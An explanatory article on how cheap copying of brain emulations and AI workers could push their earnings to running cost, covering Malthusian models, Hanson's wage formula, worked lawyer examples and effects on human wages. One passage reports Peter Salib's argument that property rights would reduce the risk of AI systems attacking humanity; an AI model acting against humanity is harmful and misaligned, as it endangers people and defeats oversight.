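# Cheap Copying of Digital Minds and the Return of Malthusian Conditions

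## Malthusian economies and workers that can be copied

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until the typical member earns only enough to stay alive. The term is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English political economist who argued that higher incomes let workers raise more surviving children, whose numbers then drive wages back down. Economists commonly think this describes most of human history, and that today's rich countries left it behind about two centuries ago. Some economists and philosophers now argue that these conditions could return for minds or AI systems that run as software and can be copied as easily as any other program. Their population could grow much faster than the economy that supports it, and competition among the copies could then push each one's earnings down to the cost of the computer it runs on.

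The argument is adapted from a simple model of farming societies. Many of the later disputes are about which of the model's assumptions still hold when the workers are software instead of peasants.

### The Malthusian model

Let output Y depend on technology A, land T and population L:

Y = A · T^(1−a) · L^a

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Because a is below 1, each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing by L gives average income:

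y = A · (T/L)^(1−a)

More people on the same land therefore means a lower y. The other half of the model concerns births and deaths. Write s for subsistence income, the lowest income on which a being can keep existing and working. Population grows while y exceeds s and shrinks while y falls short of it, so it comes to rest only where the two are equal. Setting y = s and solving for L gives the resting population:

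L* = T · (A/s)^(1/(1−a))

If a = 0.5 and there is one unit of land, a subsistence income of 1 and a technology level A of 10, the formula gives a population of 100, each with an income of 1. If an invention then doubles A to 20, income at first doubles to 2. This is above subsistence, so the population grows until it has quadrupled to 400 and income has fallen back to 1.

In that calculation, output is divided equally. Suppose instead that landlords own the land and pay each worker what the last worker hired adds to output, which in this model is a · y. Population now stops growing when that wage falls to subsistence. With A at 10, this happens at 25 workers, who produce 50 units and take home 25. The landlords keep the other 25, so a Malthusian economy can contain rich people as long as they own whatever is scarce.

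Empirical work usually replaces the sharp threshold at s with gradual responses. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the standard equations:

- wages: w = α − βp
- births: b = c₁ + γw
- deaths: d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p the logarithm of population, and α the level of technology. Births rise with wages at a rate γ (the "preventive check") and deaths fall with wages at a rate δ (the "positive check"). Population is steady when births equal deaths, which happens at a wage of

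w* = (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ)

Technology does not appear in this expression, so the resting wage depends only on how births and deaths respond to income. A population that marries late and has few children can therefore settle well above bare survival. After a shock, population growth closes a fraction β(γ + δ) of the remaining wage gap in each period. This fraction is small for humans because a population can bear only so many children in a year, so a generation or two may live well before the gain wears off. Software that people can copy on demand has no comparable limit on γ.

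The historical record supports the model's main prediction reasonably well. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries over the years 1 to 1500. Better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations but had no statistically significant effect on living standards. This is the contrast the model predicts, although income figures for those centuries are rough reconstructions, so the study could have missed a modest effect on living standards.

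### Why incomes escaped

After about 1800, average incomes in the industrialising countries kept rising because output grew faster than population. New technology and more machinery raised output, but that does not explain why population did not catch up, as it always had before.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two limits on human population growth. A couple can produce only about one child a year, and the child takes roughly 15 years to reach sexual maturity. People in rich countries also choose to have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this choice an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in an environment without contraception and do not maximise the number of descendants in the present one. On this account, Malthus was wrong about the last two centuries because humans reproduce slowly and many want few children.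 Neither limit is a law of economics, and neither need apply to a being that reproduces by copying a file. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less, since a new copy would not have to grow up before being copied itself.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the same history by which input to production was scarce. In what he calls the Malthusian Age, output took the form Y = A·F(T, L), where T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed and people could multiply, so land was valuable and the marginal human was, in economic terms, dispensable. In the Industrial Age the form became Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital such as machines and buildings. Capital could multiply faster than labour, so labour became the bottleneck. Korinek attributes high wages to this scarcity. Returns to labour rose about 20-fold above subsistence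 in the advanced countries, alongside a similar rise in output.

Korinek then writes down a possible third form, Y = A·F(K, L + M), in which M stands for AI computing power and robots that can do anything a human worker can. Because M is added to L, a human and a machine of equal ability are interchangeable, and labour is only as scarce as machines are. A Malthusian economy also needs some input that stays scarce while the workers multiply, as land did for the peasants. If every input can multiply together, output can grow without limit. Korinek's candidates for the scarce input include land, energy and raw materials.

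### Origins of the idea

The economist Robin Hanson first set out the argument in full in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that scientists would learn to copy brains into computers before they learned to program intelligence from scratch. The number of such minds could then grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and Hanson used the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied to show how wages would fall. Ten years later, Bostrom asked what such competition would do to the things people value, and described one possible future without conscious minds and another without leisure. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that copies of a single mind might cooperate so closely that they form a "superorganism", a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded his essay into a detailed picture of a society of brain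 emulations living near subsistence. Since 2023 the discussion has moved towards mainstream growth economics and towards AI systems that are not based on any particular brain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the case that a fast-growing stock of "digital workers" could speed up economic growth about tenfold, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Korinek's paper is part of the same shift. The newer work is mostly about growth and wages, and covers how the workers themselves would live in much less detail than Hanson or Bostrom did.

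### Brain emulations

The term "digital worker" covers two kinds of worker that could be copied, brain emulations and AI workers. A brain emulation (also called an upload or "em") is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. An AI worker is a trained AI system, not derived from any one person's brain, that does jobs a human would otherwise do.

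Hanson compared brain emulation to moving a program onto a new type of computer without understanding how the program works. Scientists would need a good model of each small part of the brain, a scan of how the parts connect in one individual, and a computer large enough to run the whole model, but they would not need a theory of intelligence.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent review of the field, distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. It reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary, the report's example, may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An employer might not care about the memory,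 but the distinction still matters economically. The original's general competence is what makes a copy worth paying for, and a worker who resembles the original only on familiar tasks may fail at an unfamiliar job.

By that standard, human emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at the level of single cells. Complete wiring maps existed only for small creatures such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The review estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. But the cost of reconstructing one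 neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

Most of the news since then concerns flies. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had claimed to have uploaded a fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported that a fly's wiring map, joined to a very simple model of how neurons fire, could steer a simulated fly body with "91% behavior accuracy". This figure comes from the company's own announcement. Within two weeks, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* described a preprint in which a network built from a worm's wiring also drove a fly's body. Lifelike movement is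 therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the fly's brain. The earlier fly model of 127,400 neurons, on which work of this kind draws, spans the whole brain, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that its neurons are highly simplified.

Forecasts for emulating a human brain run to decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. A somewhat more hopeful research roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and a working digital twin of the human brain in twenty. Roadmaps tend to assume that funding and collaboration will arrive, so the twenty years are better read as a goal than as a prediction. Faster computers alone would not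 be enough. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* stresses that fidelity also depends on how much of a living brain scientists can measure, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording at single-neuron resolution extremely difficult in mammals.

Learning is another important obstacle to using emulations as workers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that most existing models hold the strengths of the connections between neurons constant. An emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories or learn a skill. The memo also estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, mainly because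 the state of all the synapses has to fit in memory. This estimate is rough and could be far too high or too low, because it is unclear how much biological detail matters. If it is roughly right, the first emulations would be far too expensive to undercut human workers, and Malthusian conditions would not arise until hardware became much cheaper or the models needed less of it.

### AI workers

AI workers are already in use, though so far they take over tasks more often than whole jobs. The memo on emulation is an example. Its author worked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, supplying the ideas and heavily editing the main text, while the model wrote most of the appendices.

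What matters for the Malthusian argument is whether copying an AI system adds output without adding a person. Korinek cites a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56 percent faster. A thousand more copies of that assistant would have been of little use without more programmers to use them. A system that can do a job from start to finish on its own, however, produces more as more hardware becomes available to run it. AI systems in 2026 fall between these two cases, and how close they are to each varies by occupation. Automation of physical work lags behind. Korinek wrote in September 2024 that robots able to do any human task would probably take more than five years, although he thought that sufficiently capable AI would help to design them.

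In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment takes the place of the birth rate. The number of AI workers grows each year by the money invested in them divided by the cost of building one, minus the workers that wear out. They put that cost at about $15,000, based on a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and on the price of AI hardware when they wrote. This assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency, which could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. The LessWrong memo estimates that an emulation would need 300 to 1,000 times as many operations per second, even after allowing for various savings. An emulation needs more because it has to simulate a human brain, while an AI worker needs only the computation its job requires.

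AI workers are therefore likely to come first, which is also the memo's conclusion. This changes Hanson's 1994 argument. His uploads were people who decided whether life at a given wage was worth living and owned their earnings unless they had borrowed against them. AI workers, as firms now use them, receive no wage. Their owner collects what they earn and pays for the chips and power. A copy's income is then the revenue it brings in, and the owner has a reason to run another copy as long as it brings in more than it costs to run.

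### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject often conflate three predictions: that each copy's income will fall to its running cost, that human wages will fall, and that human living standards will fall. Each prediction depends on its own premises, and any one could come true without the others.

The prediction about copies depends on unrestricted copying and competition. If anyone may run another copy of a good worker, and many do, pay for that work falls until an additional copy barely earns enough to cover its hardware. Humans need not lose anything in the process, because copies could compete until they earn only their running costs in work that no human ever did, and the resulting cheap services could raise demand for whatever people still do better.

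Human wages fall only if digital workers are close substitutes for human ones, and only if this competition lowers wages by more than better technology and more capital raise them. In Korinek's third equation the substitution is perfect, and he concludes that wages will decline as machines accumulate. Wages could fall while copies still earn large profits for their owners, for example if chips are scarce or one firm controls the best model and limits how many copies run.

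Living standards depend on everything people receive, including income from property and transfers from the state. For example, a hypothetical household might earn $60,000 in wages and $20,000 from investments. If its wages fell to $15,000 while its investment income rose fivefold, its total income would rise from $80,000 to $115,000. A neighbour with the same wages but no investments would end up with $15,000. Hanson expected wages to fall for ordinary humans as well as uploads, but he also expected total wealth to rise, so that people with diversified assets could stop working and still grow richer. On policy, Korinek similarly argues that a small share of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers for their losses. Both describe what is possible, but Hanson conceded that political systems have often failed to find such bargains, and Korinek warned of serious political obstacles.

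Bostrom's description of an era in which average income is near subsistence also adds to the confusion, because the average includes every mind in the economy, copies as well as humans. If one human has an income of 1,000 and 999 copies have an income of 1 each, the average is just under 2. It would still be just under 1 if the human had no income.

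## How copying drives a worker's earnings down to its running cost

The prediction that copies will earn only their running cost applies ordinary supply and demand to a labour market where supply can grow very quickly. Hanson introduced the argument in 1994 with the example of a contract lawyer, and most later versions follow the same steps.

### The contract lawyer

In Hanson's example, a lawyer who is an upload does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would have her skills and memories but otherwise start from scratch. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it received at the start, covered some minimum standard of living.

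The copy may not need any money at the start. If contract lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can buy the copy's hardware and the copy can repay the loan from its wages. The original could be the lender, and Hanson suggested that the two sides might share the risk, as in a joint investment. Borrowing makes copying fast because nobody has to save up first.

Hanson then considered how the lawyer might feel about her copies. She might enjoy their company and dislike competing with them for work. Either way, there is some lowest expected income at which she would still agree to one more copy, and she will keep agreeing while the wage is above it. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage slightly. Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but this would not protect their wages, because a few willing ones could supply the entire market. Hanson concluded that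 the wage would soon fall to near the lowest level that any willing upload would accept. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their jobs even though there would be more contract lawyers in total, a large share of them copies of one person.

The same process would spread to trades in which no upload had experience. If a trade paid more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning it, and someone was willing to lend, uploads would make copies to learn it.

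A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes the last stage as an auction. Whenever an em earns more than its computing time costs, a similar em, perhaps its own copy, can offer to work for one cent less. The bidding ends only when the wage equals the cost.

### Hanson's wage formula

Hanson later gave a fuller account of the wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can make enough computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to

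w = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, T is the cost of training one worker for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is the extra pay needed to get two productive workers to compete for the job.

The training cost per hour worked depends heavily on how many copies share it. Suppose hardware costs $2 per hour worked, training for a speciality costs $1 million, and each trained copy works for 10,000 hours before its knowledge goes out of date. A single worker would have to earn $102 an hour to cover these costs. Ten copies would each have to earn $12 an hour, 100 copies $3, and 10,000 copies $2.01. Pay therefore comes close to running cost only in jobs that many identical workers can do, and a narrow speciality with room for ten would still pay several times more.

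The formula does not include talent. In passages from his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson explains that skilled people earn more today partly because there are few of them, whereas the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others. Wages would still vary with the cost of training, but most of the premium for being clever or healthy would disappear. Employers would then hire relatively more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost much more.

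The extra pay p covers the case in which capable workers exist but few want the job. Hanson requires two such workers because a lone supplier can charge almost as much as the next best alternative costs, while a second supplier of equal ability gives clients another option. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time scientists had scanned about 1,000 humans and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. If running a worker costs $2 an hour, its wage could then be up to about $8. Both figures of 1,000 are Hanson's own round estimates and are not based on experiments.

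### A worked example

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $50 an hour and that a copy costs $2 for each hour it works. Let N be the number of lawyers as a multiple of the starting number, and suppose that the wage falls with the square root of N:

w = 50/√N

With four times as many lawyers the wage is $25, and with 100 times as many it is $5, the same rate of decline as income in the farming model with a = 0.5. At $5 an additional copy still earns more than it costs to run, so copying continues until the wage reaches $2, which happens when √N = 25, or N = 625. If the number of copies doubles every week, this takes log₂ 625 ≈ 9.3 weeks, or about 65 days. For each original lawyer, total pay rises from $50 an hour to 625 × $2 = $1,250, a 25-fold increase, but each copy's whole wage now goes toward its running cost.

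The increase in total pay depends on how strongly employers respond to cheaper labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase the hours they hire when the wage falls by 1 percent. The general form of the example is

w = 50 · N^(−1/ε)

so copying stops at N = 25^ε, and total pay changes by a factor of 25^(ε−1). The square-root case has an elasticity of 2.

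| Elasticity of demand | Number of lawyers when the wage reaches $2 | Time at one doubling a week | Total pay compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 times | 65 days | 25 times |
| 1 | 25 times | 33 days | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 16 days | one fifth |

The final wage is $2 in every row. If clients buy only a few more contracts even when the price falls sharply, a small number of copies is enough to bring the wage down to $2, and lawyers as a group earn less than before.

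Hanson's work gives reasons to expect demand for labour across a whole economy to be fairly responsive to wages. He argued that employers would use cheap labour in place of equipment, so that low-wage uploads would work with fewer computers and other aids. In his book, he expects software engineers to spend more effort on making programs run fast, because their time would be cheap. He also expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income. Demand in any particular trade could still be unresponsive.

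A lower running cost increases the number of copies as well as lowering the final wage. If a copy cost 20 cents an hour to run, copying in the square-root case would continue to 62,500 times the starting number. The writer Damien Broderick thought the outcome would depend on whether an upload needed a supercomputer or something the size of a grain of sand. In *Re: overpopulation - more*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) replied that the hardware affects how many uploads there are and perhaps how fast they run, but that the prediction of subsistence wages stays the same as long as the population is physically able to grow fast enough.

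"Fast enough" here means faster than the demand for the copies' work. If demand and the number of copies both doubled once a year, the wage would stay at $50. Weekly doubling is plausible for a single trade that can take hardware from other uses, but much less so for all digital workers at once, since Hanson's estimate for the whole em economy is a doubling every few weeks. Caplan, in another post on Econlib, found even that absurd. He listed zoning, natural resources and tasks that ems might do badly as bottlenecks, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. If he is right, the fall in wages could take years. Copies that doubled once a year would take a little over nine years to bring the wage from $50 to $2 if demand did not grow. The calculation also assumes that the running cost stays at $2, although a rush to rent hardware could raise it.

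### Where copying stops

Hanson named two limits that could end the growth in copies. One is a limit of values, reached when almost no capable and versatile upload thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. In the worked example, if every upload lawyer refused to make copies that would earn less than $8 an hour, copying would stop at 39 times the starting number, and each copy would keep $6 an hour above its running cost. Hanson accepted that few of the people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence pay. But he did not expect this to hold wages up for long, because copying would favour the minority who accept less.

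The other limit is subsistence, which Hanson defined by productivity. Copies reach it when a further cut in their standard of living would reduce their output, and so their pay, so much that they could not afford even the lower standard. For example, suppose that hardware costs $1 an hour, whether or not the copy running on it is working. A copy that works 12 hours in every 24 costs $2 per hour worked. If it works 16 hours, the cost falls to $1.50. But if tiredness reduces its hourly output to 70 percent of the earlier level, the work it used to do in an hour costs about $2.14, which is more than the $2 it cost when the copy rested longer.

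Hanson thought that selection among uploads would favour whichever line of copies earned the highest long-term return on its investments, which included leisure and new skills. A line that copied itself too little would hold a shrinking share of total wealth. One that copied itself too much, for the pleasure of having more copies, would be more numerous for a while and then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. Hanson therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because they would lose what he called "frills" but keep any spending that paid for itself.

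Some copies could avoid the cost of rest. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour worked as one that works for eight hours and rests for 16. He expected most em workers to be such short-lived copies, or to retire afterwards and run slowly, which is cheaper. In his book he estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but notes that whatever such a copy learned is lost when it ends.

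It is less obvious what poverty would mean for such a worker. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan wrote for Econlib (2011) that a machine without mental states does not consume wages any more than his toaster eats bread. One reader asked how a rich robot would differ from a poor one, and whether the rich ones would have their metal shined every day. Another reader thought virtual reality would be so cheap that a robot near subsistence could work for half the day and be emperor of the galaxy for the other half.

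The emperor's palace might cost almost nothing, and Hanson agrees that ems could live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, pain or dirt, but running time stays expensive. The half-day spent as emperor uses as much hardware as the half-day at work, which doubles the cost of each hour worked, so a rival that needs less leisure can charge less. A rich em could afford to run longer, run faster and spend more of its time as it liked, while a poor one could afford little time beyond what its work required. If the worker has no experiences, even this difference disappears, and "subsistence income" describes only costs.

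### Workers that own their earnings and workers that firms own

Hanson's lawyer collects her own wages, but a firm's AI worker draws none, so copying instead lowers the price that customers pay for its work. Suppose several firms each run a model that can draft contracts. Clients pay $50 an hour for this work, and the model costs $2 an hour to run. Each firm gains $48 on every additional hour it sells, so it rents more hardware and runs more copies. To find clients for the extra hours, it has to lower its price, and its competitors have to follow. The firms stop adding copies when another hour would sell for only about $2.

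This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions about the workers. The owner does not have to find an original willing to live on low pay, and no copy has to take out a loan, because the firm invests its own or its shareholders' money. The limit of values therefore matters little, unless the law or the owner's conscience imposes a similar limit. The argument does require competition, since an owner without rivals would profit more by running fewer copies and charging more.

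Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which companies often sell for well above the cost of making another copy to recover development costs. AI firms also need to recover their training costs, but once a firm has trained a model, that money is already spent, so the firm gains from any sale above the running cost. Competition between similar models could therefore push the price too low to fund the next round of training. Some firms would then leave the market or stop training new models, and the price could recover. Over longer periods, the price of AI work should settle near the running cost plus a share of the training cost, as in Hanson's formula.

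A falling price for AI work is weak evidence that copying is driving earnings down to running cost, because cheaper chips and more efficient software would lower the price even if one firm controlled the whole market. A better test is whether the gap between the price and the running cost shrinks as more firms offer comparable models.

Ownership also decides who benefits while the wage is still falling. When the number of lawyers in the example has grown 100-fold, each copy earns $5 an hour and costs $2 to run. The remaining $3 goes to the copy if it owns its earnings, and to its owner if it doesn't. Once the wage falls to $2, nothing is left over. Hanson used this to argue that low wages would make slavery less attractive. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagined ems that cost $10 a year to run in a market that pays $100. Many people would be tempted to run hidden copies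 and take the $90 difference, but if wages were near $10 they would gain almost nothing.

Hanson's argument concerns the profit from owning a worker and does not show that ems would be free. In his exchange with Caplan on Econlib, he said he had deliberately avoided claiming that ems would not be slaves, and had said only that he saw no good reason to expect most of them to be. Caplan replied that a worker who cannot quit can be driven by threats, and gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists. An em that earns its running cost may live very differently from one whose owner pays that cost, even if their incomes are the same.

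AI workers could in principle own their earnings too. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Peter Salib argues that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the risk that they try to attack humanity. The interview also covers whether companies could profitably make AIs with such rights. The wage formula suggests that this would be difficult. A company that gave up its claim on an AI's earnings would have to recover the cost of training through a debt or a share of future income, and competition would leave the AI little more than the training term T/n to repay it with. If a competitor charged its AIs less for their training, those AIs could work for less.

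### Willing originals, loans and entry

The argument assumes, among other things, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Both assumptions are explicit in the passages Caplan quoted from the book.

Willing originals are probably not hard to find. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances, because they would not regard the copy as themselves and would not care what happened to it. But the copy might refuse to work, since it would be just as self-regarding as the original and would be the one living on $2 an hour. An employer needs someone whose copies will accept the job after they wake up in it. Fewer people meet that condition, although copies of a single productive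 person who did could fill a great many posts.

The economist Bill Woolsey, in a comment on Caplan's exchange with Hanson, asked why anyone would want to multiply ems. He saw nothing in them like the biological drive behind human population growth. Nobody builds hardware just to run free software. Hanson's mechanism doesn't need such a drive, because a lender or a firm pays for another copy when it expects the copy to earn more than it costs. Once the wage falls to the running cost, this motive disappears and copying stops.

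Lenders will offer loans only if they are safe enough. Hanson proposed that lenders could refuse an upload if another copy of the same original had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to all the copies jointly, provided the law allowed it. This deals with dishonest borrowers, but some honest ones would also fail to repay. In the worked example, one doubling beyond 625 would lower the wage to $1.41, less than the cost of running a copy. Half of the copies would then be less than a week old and still owe most of their debts. If lenders foresaw this, they would charge more or stop lending earlier, and wages would settle somewhat above $2. Otherwise, they would lose money, and some copies would be "evicted" from their hardware, in Hanson's word.

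Whether entry would stay free is harder to judge. If every owner of a good digital contract lawyer refused to make more copies, the wage would stay up. Some families of copies might well agree to limit their numbers. But Hanson pointed out that pirates could copy a stolen upload millions of times, and that some uploads might let anyone run them for free. Either would add supply that the original owners could not control. Breaking a restriction also becomes more tempting as the wage rises further above the running cost, so a restriction is hardest to maintain when it has succeeded in raising wages.

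### Time to learn a job

A copy begins with everything its original had learned, but its new job will have different clients and colleagues. Hanson acknowledged this in 1994. He wrote that fast uploads might master the written material quickly, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with others, and the first uploads would have human co-workers who could not speed up. When a reader wanted to switch off each em as soon as it had finished a task, he replied that many workers become more useful as they get to know their customers, tools and suppliers.

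In the example, the number of copies doubles every week, so only one copy in 256 has been in its post for eight weeks. If a contract lawyer needs two months to become useful to a new client, most of the copies cannot yet do the work that is supposed to lower the wage. The 65 days are therefore a lower bound, and the true figure would depend on how much of a job is the same for all employers. Standard work such as routine contracts would suit copies best, and Hanson thought that many identical lawyers might even have an advantage in building a reputation. He expected clients in creative trades to dislike the copies being so similar.

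### Whether copies create their own demand

A more fundamental objection is that new workers are also new customers. In *How safe are uploads*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, two participants under the names Constant and Vladimir discuss this at length. Constant compared the fear of uploads to the Luddites' fear of machines, and pointed out that the population of the United States had grown enormously over 200 years without wages falling. If the population increased a hundredfold, he argued, the number of people selling their work and the number buying it would both grow by the same factor, so each person could live as well as before.

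Vladimir replied that the amount of hauling grew after motor vehicles arrived, but a draft horse's work no longer covered the cost of keeping it, because machines did the same work far more cheaply. He also thought the history of immigration was a poor guide, because wages had survived immigration of a few percent a year, while uploads would be like an unlimited number of immigrants arriving overnight with every skill an employer could want. Another participant added that uploads, unlike earlier machines, would need no human operators and could do every kind of work.

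Constant's argument holds if everything else grows as fast as the number of workers, as when land and labour double together in the farming model. It fails when workers multiply faster than the other things they need, and he conceded that the case for an eventual Malthusian limit was strong. The argument also applies to the economy as a whole, so it gives little reason to expect wages in any one trade to hold up. The lawyers in the example, now 625 times as numerous, would spend their wages on chips and power and buy little legal work.

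The two came closest to agreement over an analogy of Constant's. He imagined a box that opened onto another Japan, full of people to trade with, and supposed that somebody opened another such box every day. He thought each would bring in less profit than the one before, until a new one earned only what it cost to set up, and that this might happen while most of the land was still free for humans to live on. Vladimir answered that it depended on what the people on the other side charged, since a second rich country would be a welcome trading partner, but a box of workers who asked for a few cents a year would drag down the wages of everyone who competed with them. Constant agreed with Hanson that people would stop adding workers when another one would only cover its cost, but disputed how crowded the world would be by then and how much humans would have lost.

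## What happens to human wages and human incomes

Constant and Vladimir disagreed about how much humans would lose to uploads, and economists have modeled much the same disagreement. For two centuries, machines have taken over human jobs while average wages have risen. A useful model has to explain both why wages rose and what could make them fall.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model that allows for both. In its simplest version, output is

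Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Labour is L = H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U is the number of digital workers. Korinek's later equation adds machines to labour in the same way. Hanson lets the exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling labour and capital together less than doubles output.

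As in the farming model with landlords, each worker earns what one more worker adds to output:

w = α · Y/L

As long as digital workers cost too much to build, U is zero and L is the human workforce. The wage is then a fixed fraction of output per human worker and rises as the economy grows. Ordinary computers raise output, so they raise wages.

This changes once digital workers are worth building. An investor who buys a computer wants interest on the money, plus compensation for the value the computer loses while she owns it. If P is the price of the computer, r the interest rate and g the rate at which computer prices fall, it has to earn

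(r + g) · P

each year. Hanson supposed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes g about 34.7 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $100,000 computer then has to bring in about $40,000 a year. Suppose that it can run one digital worker. As with the contract lawyers, investors will add workers until the wage is down to about $40,000. Humans who do the same work earn the same pay. Two years later the computer costs $50,000 and the wage is $20,000, and after ten years the wage is $1,250.

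The interest rate might jump when growth speeds up, which would support wages for a while. But the rate would have to keep rising very quickly to prevent any fall in wages.

### Fast growth with falling pay

For his main example, Hanson chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. If the interest rate is steady, the growth rate of output without digital workers is

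(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent

and with them it is

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent

The numerator is five times larger in the second case because labour's exponent of 0.25 now applies to something that gets 34.7 percent cheaper each year, instead of to a population that grows by 1.5 percent. The denominator is about half as large because the economy can now use its output to build more labour, which produces more output. These rates compound continuously, so growth at 45 percent raises output by 57 percent over a year and doubles it in about 18 months.

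The wage equation gives L = α · Y/w, so the number of workers grows at output's growth rate plus the rate at which wages fall, or 45 + 35 = 80 percent a year. Over two years, output becomes about 2.5 times as large and the number of workers nearly five times as large, so output per worker halves. Hanson called this a Malthusian result.

How fast wages fall depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that the performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If computer prices fell by 8 percent a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 14 percent, and wages would take more than eight years to halve. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer than ordinary processors, so the true figure probably lies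 in between. Hanson also mentioned a projection from past growth rates in which the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without any such change.

### Work that only humans can do

In the simplest model, a digital worker can replace a human in any job. Hanson then considered services that customers want from a person, perhaps because being served by a real human carries status. If such work keeps a share of 0.05 of total output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and the human wage becomes

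w = 0.05 · Y/H

This wage rises with output, by about 30 percent a year. If labour's share fell overnight from 0.25 to 0.05, human pay would drop to a fifth of its old level but recover in five and a half years.

This rise in wages depends on customers continuing to spend a twentieth of their fast-growing income on human services. The number of people who can provide these services hardly grows, so the price of an hour of their work has to double about every 28 months. If customers respond to those prices by spending a smaller share of their income on human services, wages may fall.

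Sport is a good candidate for lasting human work because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, spectators care about human struggle and achievement. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell gave another example, the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish custom in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. He thought that, by definition, no AI could earn that money. His fellow economist Andrey Fradkin said he could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting it, and Benzell answered that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

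Hanson's second model covers the jobs between these extremes. It ranks jobs by how many computers it takes to match one human. Computers do the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage, and humans do the rest. At the border, a human earns as much as the computers needed to replace them. If it takes three computers and each earns $10,000, the human earns $30,000. As computers become cheaper, the border moves into jobs where the human advantage is larger. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and increases quickly enough from one job to the next, wages can rise forever.

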